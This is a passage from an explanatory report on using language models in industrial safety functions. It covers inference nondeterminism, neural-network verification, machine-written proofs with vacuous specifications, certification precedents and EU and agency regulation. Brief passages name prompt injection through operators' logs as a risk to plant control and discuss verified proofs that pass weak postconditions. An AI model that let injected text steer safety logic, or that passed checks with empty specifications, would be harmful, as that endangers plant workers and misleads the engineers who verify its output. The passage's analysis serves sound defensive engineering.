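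A forum post about this work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, and that all 1,000 runs gave the same answer once the routines added numbers in a fixed order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors can also change a model's answers. It finds the problem worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

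A plant can avoid most of this by running the model on a dedicated computer, sending it one request at a time, and keeping the chip and software the same. It should repeat its tests whenever it replaces the processor with a newer version.

### What repeatability does not prove

Repeatable inference is useful because engineers can replay an incident and see the same failure. When the possible inputs are few enough to test them all, engineers also need to test each one only once.

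But a model that always answers "no gas" is perfectly repeatable, and it misses every report of gas. Switching sampling off makes the model either always right or always wrong on a given entry. Suppose it has to choose between "gas" and "no gas" for an entry that does report gas. With sampling off, it always picks the answer with the higher score. If it got the entry wrong three times in ten with sampling on, it will now get it right every time, but if it got it wrong six times in ten, it will now get it wrong every time, which is a systematic failure.

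Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. "Gas smell by pump 2" and "smell of gas near pump 2" are different inputs, and a correct answer to one does not guarantee a correct answer to the other.

### Proving something about every input

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines *formal verification* of a neural network as deciding whether a stated property of the output holds for every input in a stated set. The verifier either proves that the property holds or finds a *counterexample*, an input for which it doesn't.

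Suppose a small network at the reactor receives the pressure and temperature and computes one score for "close" and one for "continue". A useful property would be that the "close" score is higher than the "continue" score at every pressure from 20 to 30 bar and every temperature from 0 to 300 °C. Testers could try a million combinations and still miss a failure at values between those they tested.

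The usual method is to calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take for any permitted input. The verifier treats the permitted inputs as a box, here a rectangle of pressures and temperatures, and works out the bounds layer by layer. If the lowest possible "close" score is above the highest possible "continue" score, it has proved the property.

The bounds are always safe but often too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. One unit computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, another computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the output is their sum, 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier adds the two units' ranges, each −2 to 2, and gets an output range of −4 to 4, ignoring that both units depend on the same inputs.

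If the property is that the output stays above −3.5, this first attempt is inconclusive. The verifier can then split the box in half. With *x*₂ between −1 and 0, the first unit ranges from −2 to 1 and the second from −1 to 2, so the output is at least −3. The other half gives the same bound, which proves the property for the whole box. Better methods also track how each unit depends on the original inputs. The tool α,β-CROWN combines splitting with this tracking, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes it processing tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once. In the worst case, though, the number of splits grows exponentially with the size of the network.

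### ACAS Xu

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had calculated a table of the best advice for each kind of encounter, but the table, at about two gigabytes, was too large for the aircraft's computers. Researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks with 300 hidden units each. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

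In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and used it on these networks. They proved that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found a counterexample to one of the other properties they checked, which is as useful to a developer as a proof.

ACAS Xu had two advantages that a language model lacks. Its inputs are five physical quantities, so "straight ahead and approaching" can be translated directly into a range of values for each one. The table also existed before the network, so the developers knew the right advice for every situation.

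### How far verification had come by 2026

Verifiers have since been applied to much larger networks, although mostly to prove more modest properties. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that thirteen tools entered the annual competition and α,β-CROWN won. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu. They also include VGG16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a small vision transformer, which shares its basic design with language models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for a large network that sorts pictures into 100 classes.

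For image networks like these, the property verified is typically *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same answer for one particular picture if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. The proof doesn't cover pictures outside that range. Ladner and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

Memory limits the size of the networks that can be verified. A single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and the verifier must also store its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin roughly halved the peak memory by spreading the work over two processors, but with deeper networks the bounds became too loose to be useful. A second method kept the bounds exact but saved less memory. A large language model can have a thousand times as many weights as VGG16.

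Rounding is a problem here too, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the real network rounds. A proof with no margin may therefore not hold on the plant's computer, so it would help to prove that the "close" score wins by a clear margin. The verifier can also have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and an assessor would also want evidence that the tool's proofs can be trusted.

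### The property nobody can write down

Even a verifier with unlimited memory could not prove that a model recognises every dangerous instruction, because a proof requires mathematical definitions of both the inputs and the correct output. The output is easy to define, since the model only has to answer "dangerous". The inputs would have to include all dangerous instructions and no harmless ones, and nobody has a formula for that set. "Open the feed valve" may be dangerous at one moment and routine an hour later, and people can phrase it in endless ways. If engineers had such a formula and a computer could evaluate it, they could use it instead of the model.

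Local robustness doesn't carry over well to text either. Changing a picture's pixels slightly almost never changes what it shows, so it makes sense to verify a box of inputs around it. But adding two short words to "open the valve" gives "do not open the valve", which means the opposite. Engineers could list acceptable synonyms for each word of a sentence and have the verifier check every combination, but the proof would cover only those rewordings of that sentence.

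The properties engineers can state are properties of numbers, such as the 20-bar rule for the small network. Proving that the network follows this rule would be valuable if the network also detected trouble at lower pressures, because the proof would show that the network is never worse than the rule. But it would not show that the network's decisions below 20 bar are correct, and those decisions are the only reason to have a network.

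### Turning the model into a table

If the model is too large to verify, engineers might build a smaller system that imitates it on one task, a process called *distillation*. They run the model on many situations, record its outputs, and fit the simpler system to them. The result could be a small network, a lookup table or a *decision tree*, which reaches a decision through a fixed series of checks, such as whether the pressure is above 18 bar or whether the feed valve is open.

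The form of the logic affects how easily an assessor can check it. A verifier can check a small network with a few numerical inputs. A table for two banded readings and six yes-or-no fields has 160,000 entries, which would take one reviewer about 2,700 hours at a minute each. A tree with 40 end points has only 40 rules, which a process engineer could review in a day or two. The tree would probably lose some of the model's finer distinctions, possibly in rare situations that few of the recorded answers covered.

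The engineers still have to show that the tree's rules are right for the reactor, as they would if a colleague had proposed them. Measuring how closely the tree matches the model doesn't show this, because the model's answers were never certified. A tree that agrees with the model 99 per cent of the time may have copied its mistakes.

The tree is no longer a language model in any useful sense. It neither reads nor produces text, its rules can be based on numbered requirements, and an assessor could treat it as conventional software. A small distilled network that still reads free-text log entries is closer to the original. It can't chat, but it can still misread an entry because of how someone worded it, and most of the other difficulties remain too. Distillation therefore helps most when the result no longer has to read language, and in that case the language model has only helped with design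 work that was finished before the plant started up.

### The model in the design office

Once engineers accept that, they can skip the recorded answers and ask the model to draft the trip's logic. The plant then runs an ordinary program, which the engineers can review, trace and test with the techniques that each SIL requires. A prompt injection in the operators' log can't reach it.

A language model that writes the safety logic counts as a development tool. IEC 61508 puts tools in three classes according to whether their mistakes can't affect the program (T1), could hide a fault in it (T2) or could introduce one (T3). The model is a T3 tool, for which developers normally need evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation. They can't get that evidence for a language model because no documentation says which code should follow from which prompt. The standard's alternative is to control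 the failures that the tool's mistakes could cause, which for a language model means verifying everything it writes. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, similarly requires a tool to be qualified if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output.

| What the model drafts | Tool class | What has to catch its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | T1, going by the standard's examples | Review by people who know the process |
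| Tests | T2 | Review, and faults planted on purpose to see whether the tests find them |
| Code | T3 | Review, static analysis and tests from another source |
| Proofs | T2 | A proof checker, which then needs its own evidence |

The first row shows a weakness in applying the old tool classes to language models. T1 suits a program that stores and numbers requirements, but a language model that drafts them also supplies their content. If it writes 30 bar instead of 20, code and tests that correctly follow the requirement will both use the wrong number.

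Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, instead grade such uses by how independently the model works and how much harm a wrong output could do. They rate automated drafting of requirements and test cases as medium risk as long as a person can still validate the result. They rate a use as high risk when the model works with high autonomy and its output directly affects control logic or verification results. They also warn that engineers who rely on generated material may lose the knowledge they need to check it. The verification column in the table depends on that knowledge, and its loss could take years to show.

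### How good is generated safety code?

Most published studies of code written to safety rules are small, and they become outdated quickly. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for checksum programs that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. None of the programs complied. They were 52 to 69 lines long and had between 13 and 67 violations. DeepSeek's had the fewest, but it didn't compile.

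Newer models would surely do better, and the result was not very alarming to begin with. Many of the violations were careless conversions between number types, some in the code that demonstrated the checksums. An ordinary analysis tool found them all, and ChatGPT corrected one when Umer pointed it out. Mistakes that a tool can detect cause developers little trouble.

The serious mistakes are misunderstandings of the task, since code can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing. In the repeat of the multi-version experiment, different AI coding agents misunderstood the task in the same ways, just as students had in the original. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes AI agents writing security software, singles out the generated tests for review because they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program. If a plant uses a model to draft the trip logic, a person should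 write at least the tests for the dangerous cases, working directly from the hazard analysis.

### Machine-written proofs

A proof can replace much of the reviewing and testing of code. The developers state in a formal language what the program must do, and a *proof checker* confirms each step of a proof that the program always does it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for a language model. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to know the model's failure rate for this task.

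Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The operating system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that its specification alone took years of expert work. AI has quickly lowered the cost. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the result in its title.

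EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned 239 existing test programs for these libraries into proofs. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to a single-threaded program running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched some bugs along the way.

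That result is strong, but it covers a limited property. A trip program that can never crash would be a real gain for a safety controller, but it could still have the wrong pressure limit, like the program with 30 bar in place of 20.

Models can also prove functional properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of code from the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The logic of a pressure trip is far smaller than that code.

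Model-written proofs could matter most at the upper levels. SIL 4 calls for formal notation and the most rigorous techniques available, and a proof is the kind of systematic reasoning that the R3 grade describes. Few companies could afford such proofs before. If a model writes them, a manufacturer of SIL 2 equipment might get better evidence about its software than SIL 3 developers usually have. The hardware still needs its own failure calculation, because a proof about the program doesn't cover physical faults such as a sticking valve.

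### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The checker compares the program with whatever specification it receives, even a weak one. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an existing research method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

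The method's example prompt contained no postconditions either, so the model wasn't cheating. A postcondition that stands on its own can also still be useful. But the result is a reason not to report a single "verified" percentage. Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions never mention the specification. Of the programs that passed, 11 to 15 per cent still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, the verifier will accept a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

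A specification can also be empty, meaning that its conditions can never be met, and this can be hard to notice. Tolmach and Klaus cite a case in which a tool had to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never applies and the false statement becomes provable.

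The same mistake could occur in the reactor's trip. Suppose the specification states "if the sensor is healthy and the pressure is above 20 bar, the valve closes", and later defines a healthy sensor as one that reads between 0 and 20 bar. No reading can meet both conditions. A program that never closes the valve would satisfy this specification, and the checker would confirm that it does.

### Who reads the specification?

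So a person has to read the specification, though the proofs leave less to read. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust, by Chaudhuri and colleagues' count. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) makes the same division. Nobody needs to trust the proofs or intermediate steps, because the checker verifies them, but the formal specification needs careful human review and testing.

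That review is hard work. The cryptography company Succinct found in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that preparing the definitions for human auditors was the main bottleneck, harder than the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time making them legible. Handing the review to another model is risky, since Tolmach and Klaus mention a study in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications' failures.

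*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) recommends writing the specification before the code, since a specification written afterwards only describes what the code already does. Engineers can also test the specification by itself. For example, if it accepts a record in which the pressure reaches 25 bar and the valve stays open, it is wrong. This check would have exposed the "healthy sensor" mistake.

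The reviewers also need to know what the proof depends on. The proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* cover the source code, but the machine runs the output of an unverified compiler. Symbolic Software (2026), a sharp critic of one supplier, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong results because of a bug in one of its internal components. Bhargavan (2026), writing for a company that sells verified code, argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* for stating exactly what has been proved and what is assumed. An assessor would expect a safety manual to list both.

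All of this is manageable for the reactor's trip. The specification might fill a page. It would define what happens when the sensor signal is lost, whether the valve may reopen automatically when the pressure falls back to 19 bar, and whether "20 bar" includes atmospheric pressure. A process engineer can check every line in an afternoon. Whether 20 bar is the right limit depends on the relief valve, the reaction rate and the shutdown time, which the engineer has to get from the plant.

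## What have certifiers, regulators and lawmakers accepted so far?

Certifiers have approved a few products that contain neural networks, and a road authority has approved a car that steers itself with a trained system. None of these approvals covers a language model, but they are the nearest precedents. Their value as precedents depends on what the certifier assessed, because a certificate that a company announces as a first for AI may cover a camera, a chip design or an engineering department's processes.

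### A camera that stops a machine

The closest precedent is NeuraSafe, a camera from the small Czech company Invanta. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that the camera has a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. The camera uses a neural network to detect people around a machine. If someone is in a dangerous zone, it stops the machine, prevents it from starting or warns the operator. TÜV issued the certificate, according to Technický týdeník, a Czech engineering newspaper.

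The network's output is part of the safety function here, because the machine keeps moving if the network fails to detect someone. So a certifier has apparently accepted a trained network in the role that TR 5469 calls A1, at the lowest integrity level. Invanta's announcement gives no failure rate and no limits on lighting or distance, so outsiders can't tell how TÜV dealt with missed people. Certificates can be more informative. For example, exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair lists a systematic capability of SC 2, performance level d and the device's failure rates.

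NeuraSafe's SIL 1 certificate is enough for some machines but not others, although Technický týdeník also writes that it means a workplace guarded by the camera can count as truly safe. The camera could guard a machine that needs only performance level b or c. The press described earlier needs level e, which requires at least SIL 3, so the camera could not replace its light curtain.

Service records can help at this level. Invanta had sold more than 70 units of an earlier model, NeuraSmart, by the time of the newspaper's report. Seventy cameras running continuously would take about six months to accumulate the 300,000 hours that the zero-failure rule requires for SIL 1. But NeuraSmart is a different product, and hours when nobody walks into the zone provide no evidence about whether the camera misses people.

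The language model most similar to this camera is the narrow one that only detects whether a log entry reports a smell of gas. A general-purpose model that monitors the whole reactor has little in common with the camera.

Certification of AI cameras also remains unsettled, despite one certificate. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a person-detection system that is still a prototype, and *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) calls AI perception a promising solution, not an established one. Other camera makers have obtained different kinds of approval. *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* reports that the German construction industry's accident insurer tested LUIS Technology's camera for construction machines under two of the industry's test principles, GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71, but the announcement doesn't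 mention a SIL.

### What car certificates cover

Car companies hold more AI certificates than machine builders, but most of these certificates cover procedures. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) calls Geely the first car maker with a certified AI safety process. A year later, TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate, for the management processes at the development centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese manufacturer. In October 2026 TÜV Süd certified that Mobileye follows ISO 21448, the standard on harm from systems that work as designed, in developing its automatic emergency braking. According to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026), the auditors looked at how Mobileye identifies and reduces risks, including those caused by the limits of its sensors.

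These certificates have some value. Assessors have always examined how a company works, and TÜV Rheinland says that for AI they need to look at datasets, models and training as well as software. A language model supplier could seek a similar audit, which would give a plant more information about the supplier's records. But auditing the supplier's process doesn't establish how often a particular network misses a pedestrian.

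A product certificate may not cover a neural network. *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, for a chip design that protects Ethernet messages inside a vehicle from tampering and keeps their timing predictable. AI software in the car may rely on those messages, but the chip design doesn't determine when the car brakes.

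NVIDIA's certificates are similar. According to NVIDIA, TÜV Süd certified its operating system and development process to ASIL D, and TÜV Rheinland assessed its driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronics.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory for its partners' products. The accreditation record from ANAB (2025), an American accreditation body, lists the laboratory as a "second party" body that checks hardware against NVIDIA's own safety requirements. A sensor maker can use the laboratory's report as supporting evidence for a final certification or type approval, according to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, but another organization still has to grant either one.

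### A learned driver with a human supervisor

The most ambitious approval so far is for Tesla's FSD Supervised, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on 10 April 2026. Tesla says it trained the system on billions of kilometres of driving (Electrek, 2026). The test programme covered 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 scenarios on test tracks.

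These figures would not support a SIL. At an average of 50 km/h, 1.6 million kilometres take 32,000 hours. Even if the system had no dangerous failures in that time, the zero-failure rule would support only a claim that its dangerous failure rate is below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly nine times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

RDW didn't need that result because it approved a driver assistance system, not a self-driving car. The driver remains legally responsible and must be able to take over immediately. In an industrial plant's terms, the driver is the protection layer. This role is demanding because someone who has watched the car drive well for months has to notice a rare dangerous mistake within seconds.

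The approval has other limits. It rests partly on an exemption for new technology in EU vehicle law, and at first it was valid only in the Netherlands. In June, the Finnish transport agency was still assessing the system for Finnish conditions (Traficom, 2026). RDW stresses that the American and European versions are not comparable, so one version's record cannot simply be used as evidence about the other. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it collected its own data before the approval and continues to monitor the system on the road.

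| Product | What the certifier or authority assessed | Level | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraSafe camera | The device | SIL 1 | None named, and the maker offers it where fences or light beams don't suffice |
| LUIS EDGE camera | The device, under construction-industry principles | No SIL stated | The machine's operator |
| Mobileye emergency braking | The development process | None | The driver |
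| Geely and Dongfeng | Company processes | None | Depends on the car |
| Synopsys chip design | Protection of messages | ISO/PAS 8800 product certificate | Depends on the car |
| NVIDIA DriveOS 6.0 | The operating system | ASIL D | Conventional software beside the learned planner |
| Tesla FSD Supervised | The driver assistance system in the car | Type approval, not a SIL or ASIL | The driver |

No language model appears in this table. One could have been certified without publicity, but that is unlikely, since Invanta, Geely, Synopsys and Mobileye all announced firsts that were much less surprising.

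Railways have no comparable product. The German research project safe.trAIn worked from 2022 to 2024 on how to argue that a neural network can safely detect obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. Its results may help a manufacturer prepare a safety case, but they do not count as an approval.

### The TÜV certificates that start in 2027

Language models may soon carry a different kind of TÜV certificate. The TÜV companies will begin regular operation of a joint AI certification programme in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. They piloted it with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, lists three certificates that companies can choose independently.

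| Certificate | What the auditors do |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Check basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside high-risk uses |
| AI Risk Coverage | Assess the risks of a specific use, and check through documents and site visits how the supplier limits them |
| AI Assurance | Also test selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs |

AI Assurance comes closest to what a safety engineer would want, because it involves testing the system itself. A plant could use the test results as evidence of robustness. But none of the three descriptions includes a maximum rate of dangerous failure or a safe state, so certification would still not provide a PFD for the reactor's risk calculation.

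Buyers could confuse the two kinds of certificate, since TÜV companies issue both. In a survey that Hesse cites, 73 per cent of 1,009 people considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Few of them would know that a TÜV mark on a chatbot means something different from a TÜV certificate for a safety controller. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* calls for independent tests of the most advanced models and for building up the expertise to carry them out.

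### Nine agencies advise against it

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published cybersecurity guidance for *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance lists prompt injection among the risks to industrial plants and contains the bluntest official statement on language models. CISA and ASD's ACSC, which led the work, write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

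The agencies give two reasons for that statement. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can produce a plausible but false answer that would mislead operators. They add elsewhere that auditors may find it hard to trace a model's decisions, that AI may be too slow for industrial control's strict timing, and that plants may struggle to show that AI meets safety standards.

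The guidance accepts some uses of AI. It describes modern controllers that run small, pre-trained predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state. It places language models much further from the machinery, typically in a company's business network, where they might use data exported from the plant to plan maintenance, improve workflows or support people's decisions. The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to such a model, so that the model has no standing connection into the plant.

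For AI that does influence control, they recommend limiting what it can do without a person in the loop and including a mechanism that reverts to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that when AI acts on the process directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. Operators also need to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events, and a stop-only model on the press would raise the same problem.

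The agencies don't discuss a model that can only request a stop. Read literally, their advice covers such a model, because requesting a stop is a safety decision. But their reasons for the advice apply much less, because a complete certified system operates alongside the model and nobody relies on the model's answer.

The guidance is advice and carries no penalty. It contains no measurements of how often language models fail, so its "almost certainly" is a judgement based on the models and evidence available in 2025. A company with strong evidence for one narrow task could dispute it, but an accident investigator would ask why the company had gone against the advice of nine agencies.

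### Regulators in Britain and in aviation

HSE explains that Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to reach them, so it already applies to AI. A company that uses AI where it affects safety must assess the risks, including cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. The law therefore doesn't forbid a language model in the reactor's trip, but it provides no procedure for getting one approved. The company would have to justify its choice, which would be hard when a simple pressure trip does the same job.

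HSE wants AI to become a risk managed like any other. With support from the AI Security Institute, it has studied AI in process safety at major-hazard sites. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the law applies to AI and research on how people's own performance changes when they leave thinking to a machine, known as *cognitive offloading*. That research matters for models that only advise, because an operator who can no longer diagnose an alarm without help is a weaker protection layer.

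HSE also worked with the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency on a *regulatory sandbox* for AI in nuclear installations. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission. This helps them find out what evidence they would need, but it doesn't license the proposed use.

Aviation regulators have gone further in sorting uses by how much authority the AI has. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that distinguishes three levels. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person as a team, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. The guidance covers Level 1 and 2 systems that finish learning before they go into use.

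These levels measure authority, not reliability, so Level 1 is not equivalent to SIL 1. A model that explains an alarm to a pilot would be Level 1, but it might still need strong evidence if a wrong explanation could lead to a crash. A model that acts within half a second, as the reactor's trip does, leaves a person no time to take part, so it would most naturally belong at Level 3, for which the guidance provides no method.

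### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the directive under which exida certified the ultrasonic sensor. The regulation has a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It does not forbid these components, but their manufacturers must have an independent *notified body* assess them instead of declaring conformity on their own authority. The same requirement applies to a machine with such a system built in, but only for that system.

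Lawyers and engineers can disagree about whether a model with frozen weights is "self-evolving". On the narrow reading it isn't, because its behaviour no longer changes. The regulation supports this reading where it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after its sale. On the broad reading it is, because its behaviour evolved during training instead of being programmed line by line. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, support the broad reading. They justify outside assessment partly on the grounds that these components are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of a frozen network. The narrow reading would also exclude almost every model used for safety, since safety engineers generally insist that a model stop learning before use.

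The broad reading seems to fit the regulation's purpose better, while the narrow reading seems closer to its wording. But the dispute matters less than it appears to, because another list in the regulation covers devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions, whether or not they learn. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard yet covers a trained network used for a safety function. A company that sold a frozen language model as the logic unit of a press would therefore need a notified body to assess it under either reading.

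The notified body would then face the technical problem described in the earlier sections. The regulation requires it to assess the component but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for a language model.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "safety component" more broadly than engineers use "safety function". The Act's original wording covers both a component that fulfils a safety function and one whose failure endangers people or property. A model that sets the reactor's cooling flow could therefore be a safety component in law, even though a functional safety engineer would give it no SIL.

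The Act's main duties apply to safety components that it classes as *high-risk*. A component is high-risk if certain EU product laws cover it, or the product it belongs to, and require an outside assessment. A pressure trip sold as a safety device for vessels would probably qualify, because the Pressure Equipment Directive generally puts such devices in its strictest class. A component is also high-risk if it helps to run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals mention systems that monitor water pressure.

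The EU AI Act permits high-risk systems, but the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no maximum failure rate, so a model could comply with the Act without qualifying for SIL 1.

The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, which can include overriding its output or halting it. This duty is hard to apply to a trip, because nobody can approve a trip's decision within 500 milliseconds, and a person who can override the trip can also defeat it. Halting must also leave the system in a safe state, so a designer could provide both human control and protection by making the feed valve close whenever someone switches the model off.

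Only some systems need outside assessment. For products, the supplier follows the procedure in the product law, which usually involves a notified body. For critical infrastructure, the Act lets the supplier do the assessment itself, so a language model that controlled pressure in a water network could meet the Act's procedure without an outside certifier. To claim a SIL, the network's owner would separately need a functional safety assessment. At SIL 1, another person in the same company can carry it out.

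A plant's owner can also take on these duties unintentionally. If a company buys a general-purpose model and uses it for a high-risk purpose the supplier didn't intend, the Act treats the company as the provider of the resulting system. For example, an engineer who connected an office chatbot to the reactor's feed valve could make the owner responsible for documentation that only the model's developer could write.

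The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. The amendments also appear to leave machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, under which AI requirements will follow, so a maker of press controls would need to check the final text before planning for both laws. Most of the Act already did not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. These have their own approval laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds AI rules to those laws.
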